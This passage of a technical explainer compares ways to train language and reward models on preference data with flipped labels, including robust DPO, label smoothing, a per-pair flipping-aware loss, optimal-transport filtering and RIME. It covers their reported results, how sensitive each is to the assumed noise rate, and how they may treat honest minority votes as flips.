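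Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on a small language model, GPT-2 Large, that continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled which of two continuations was more positive, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the model's reviews averaged 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. Ordinary DPO also scored 0.99 when no labels were flipped. When the researchers instead used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

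This test was favorable because the flips were uniform and the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores. They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's human votes without adding flips. Its win rate against the responses annotators had chosen improved by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing.

### Choosing ε when nobody knows it

Robust DPO is sensitive to a wrong value of ε. The next table uses the earlier example, with a true gap of 2.20 and a real flip rate of 10%.

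| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap, smoothing | Fitted gap, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 10% | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 15% | 0.96 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 0.81 | No finite gap |

If ε is set too low, robust DPO corrects only part of the shrinkage. If ε is set too high, robust DPO exaggerates the gap, and an ε of 20% would imply that A's true share is above 100%.

Developers could easily set the noise rate too high, because published rates often come from disagreement between people. *ROPO*, for example, cites noise levels of 20% to 40%. If the real flip rate is 15% and a developer enters the 25% annotator disagreement rate instead, robust DPO trains toward a preference share of 106% where the true share is 90%.

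In their proofs, Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known. For practical use, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. On Anthropic's votes, 0.1 gave the highest accuracy of the values they tried (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), but a smaller one might have done better. Accuracy is also a weak guide to choosing ε, because ε mainly changes the size of the gaps.

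According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library offers both losses with a default flip rate of 0, which makes each the same as ordinary DPO. Users who want to allow for wrong labels have to set a higher rate themselves. For the robust loss, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page gives the allowed range as 0 up to, but not including, 0.5.

Another approach allows for a range of possible preferences instead of assuming a single flip rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst case within a set range. Its method, DPO-PRO, amounts to DPO with an added penalty, and the paper reports that it handles noisy preferences better than earlier DPO variants. The developer must choose the width of the range instead of a flip rate.

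### A separate flip rate for each pair

Real flip rates probably vary, since two long technical answers are harder to judge than two short greetings. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore gives each pair $x$ its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ and uses what it calls a flipping-aware loss:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the flip-rate formula, so minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation on the labels as recorded. With $\varepsilon_x$ at 0.1, the loss on one label is at most $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, whereas the ordinary loss grows without limit as the model's probability for that label approaches zero.

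The losses also differ in how strongly each label changes the model. Suppose the model already favors the right response by 5 and ε is 0.1. The weights below multiply the change that each label causes, and a negative weight shrinks the gap between the recorded winner and loser:

| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Label smoothing | −0.093 | 0.893 |
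| Robust DPO | 0.132 | 1.118 |
| Flipping-aware | 0.006 | 0.050 |

If 10% of such labels are flipped, the flipped labels far outweigh the correct ones under ordinary DPO, but the correct ones slightly outweigh them under robust DPO and the flipping-aware loss. Robust DPO does this by making every label count for more, while the flipping-aware loss mostly ignores labels to which the model assigns very low probability. When $\varepsilon_x$ is one half, a label has no effect, and above one half, training treats its reverse as correct.

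A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and implicit DPO rewards. After a warm-up stage for the regression, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

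All six inputs to the regression are the same whichever response the person chose. The regression can therefore learn that people often make mistakes on long responses, but not that they make them by choosing the longer one. Choosing the longer response produces a wrong label only when the shorter one is better, so the method can't represent one of the most harmful kinds of mistake.

The paper tested the loss on HH_Golden and UltraFeedback, with 0% to 40% of labels flipped. The results for the one-billion-parameter model at 40% show how it compared with ordinary DPO and three robust methods, including one from *ROPO*:

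| Method | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 60.9% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 67.1% |
| Robust DPO | 56.8% | 54.1% | 47.7% | 57.8% |
| ROPO | 62.0% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 67.3% |
| Flipping-aware | 98.8% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 69.8% |

On UltraFeedback at the same flip rate, the flipping-aware loss also raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 56% with ordinary DPO to 69%, and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 59%.

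The way the paper flipped labels helps explain these large gains. A randomly initialised logistic model assigned each pair a flip probability based on its features, and the researchers reversed every label with a probability of at least 0.8. This made all the labels in one region of the data wrong and left the rest untouched. A method that estimates flips with another logistic model can find that region and reverse its labels. The researchers made the task harder by giving their method only the length features, but the flips still followed the kind of pattern it was built to detect. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (70.8% against 67.2%), so the added flips had removed little information that the method could use.

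With no added label flips, the flipping-aware loss had a win rate of 88.7% on HH_Golden, compared with 87.0% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback the two were practically equal. Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets, with win rates of 77.3% and 65.6%. Robust DPO and ordinary DPO have identical losses when ε is 0, so either the researchers used a higher value or results vary considerably between runs.

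The paper's two proofs also don't cover real training, which starts with neither the right flip rates nor the right preferences. One proof shows that the loss leads to the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and the other shows that the flip rates converge quickly if the preferences are already right. A surprising label can mean that the flip rate is high or that the preference is weaker than the model predicts, and one vote per pair is little evidence for telling which.

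### Leaving labels out with optimal transport

Pan and colleagues drop suspect labels during training and don't estimate a flip rate for each one. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. It works with ratings of single responses, simplified to good or bad:

1. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
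2. The reward model predicts a rating for every response.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching each recorded rating to each prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two texts plus the loss between the rating and the prediction.
4. It finds the cheapest set of matches that covers a share κ of the ratings and leaves out the rest.
5. The reward model trains on the matched ratings, and the cycle starts again.

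If nine similar answers have good ratings and a tenth has a bad one, matching the bad rating to any of the nearby predictions adds a large penalty, and so does matching it to a distant text with a bad prediction. With a κ of 0.9, the program can leave that rating out.

The best choice of κ, the share of ratings kept, depends on the unknown flip rate. Pan and colleagues found that the best value was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, which they knew because they had added the errors themselves. A κ of 0.8 discards a fifth of the ratings even if all of them are correct.

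On three datasets, SelectiveRM had the lowest mean squared error of the methods tested. On HelpSteer, the error fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The next best method, ILDE, was close, with errors of 0.066 and 0.062. When the researchers used the reward models to train language models, those trained with SelectiveRM scored at most 1.3 percentage points higher on safety than those trained with ILDE.

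Pan and colleagues chose these datasets because Cleanlab had flagged few of their labels. They didn't train on HH-RLHF or SHP, where Cleanlab had flagged far more, so the results don't show how the method handles the human votes they considered noisiest. They acknowledge that the method depends on correct ratings being more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are. If many annotators overrate long answers, those ratings will be consistent with one another and the method will keep them.

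### When errors follow the features of behavior

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) shows how a method built for uniform label flips can fail on other kinds. The researchers used comparisons between short clips of movement to train three simulated robots to walk or run. A program that knew the true reward labelled each pair, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in different patterns. One pattern concentrated flips on similar clips, another on clips that differed in the force applied at the joints, and a third on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally.

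They used RIME, a method that trusts labels close to its reward model's predictions and drops or reverses those that contradict them strongly. The table shows the average reward that the robots earned with 40% of labels flipped:

| Pattern of flips | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 309 | 102 |
| Similar clips | 360 | 270 | 89 |
| Pairs the reward model scores almost equally | 113 | 2 | 120 |
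| Both of these combined | 170 | 0 | 91 |

The HalfCheetah agent learned nothing useful under the last two patterns, although it still learned to run when the same number of labels were flipped uniformly at random. RIME looks for labels to which the reward model assigns low probability, but if the model puts a pair at 50–50, neither label stands out. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' proof that flips in close comparisons look like ordinary upsets.

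Non-uniform errors don't always do more harm than uniform ones, however. Li and colleagues report that at a flip rate of 10%, the eight non-uniform patterns led to lower rewards than uniform flips in 83% of cases (20 of 24). By their published averages, the count was 11 of 24 at a flip rate of 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Each average comes from five runs that often differed widely. In the Walker task, with 40% of labels wrong, the agent learned three times as much when the errors were on similar clips as when they were random, probably because confusing two clips of nearly equal value does little harm.

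Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not remove noise. RIME came first in 6% of cases with HalfCheetah, 37% with Walker and 44% with Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result suggests that removing noise did harm.

The flips near the reward model's 50–50 line also shift as the model learns, while human mistakes don't. People may find some of these pairs easy, as in Wu's experiment with the smallest margins.

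### Artificial flips and honest disagreement

In all of these experiments, the researchers treated existing labels, a classifier or a known reward as the truth and then deliberately added errors, without knowing which human labels were mistakes. Such tests can show whether a method handles a given pattern of errors, but not whether people make errors in that pattern.

The pattern of labeling errors can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images of a pole balanced on a cart, and it chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, mostly when the images were similar. A program trained on its choices still scored −201, where closer to zero is better, while one trained on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate scored −2,237. Two larger versions of the model made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes did more harm than uniform flips at the same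 rates. The researchers ran each of these tests only once, and they leave tests with people to future work.

A better test would collect two votes on each pair, one made in a hurry and one made with time to check. The same person could cast both votes some days apart, to keep differences in taste out of the comparison. Researchers could then train a model on the hurried votes with each loss and measure how well each resulting model predicts the careful votes.

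Like the filters that remove suspect labels, all these methods can treat a sincere minority vote as a flip. Suppose everyone votes carefully and 90% prefer A. With ε set to 0.1, label smoothing reduces A's share to 82%, while robust DPO raises it to 100%, treating every vote for B as a flip. If 70% prefer A and a developer mistakes the disagreement for a flip rate of 25%, robust DPO raises A's share to 90%. Optimal transport has a similar effect when it leaves out ratings that differ from those of similar responses.

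*When Human Preferences Flip* tries to separate flipped labels from honest variation by attributing flips to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, and using the Bradley–Terry model to account for honest variation. The distinction is sensible, but a training set with one vote per pair provides little evidence for telling the two apart.

Gold questions could supply some of that evidence, because their answers don't depend on taste. If a company's annotators get 50 out of 1,000 wrong, their flip rate on such questions is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. They may make more mistakes on harder pairs, so 5% could be too low for the whole dataset. With robust DPO, an estimate that is too low is safer than one that is too high, because it leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected but doesn't turn a majority preference into a unanimous one.
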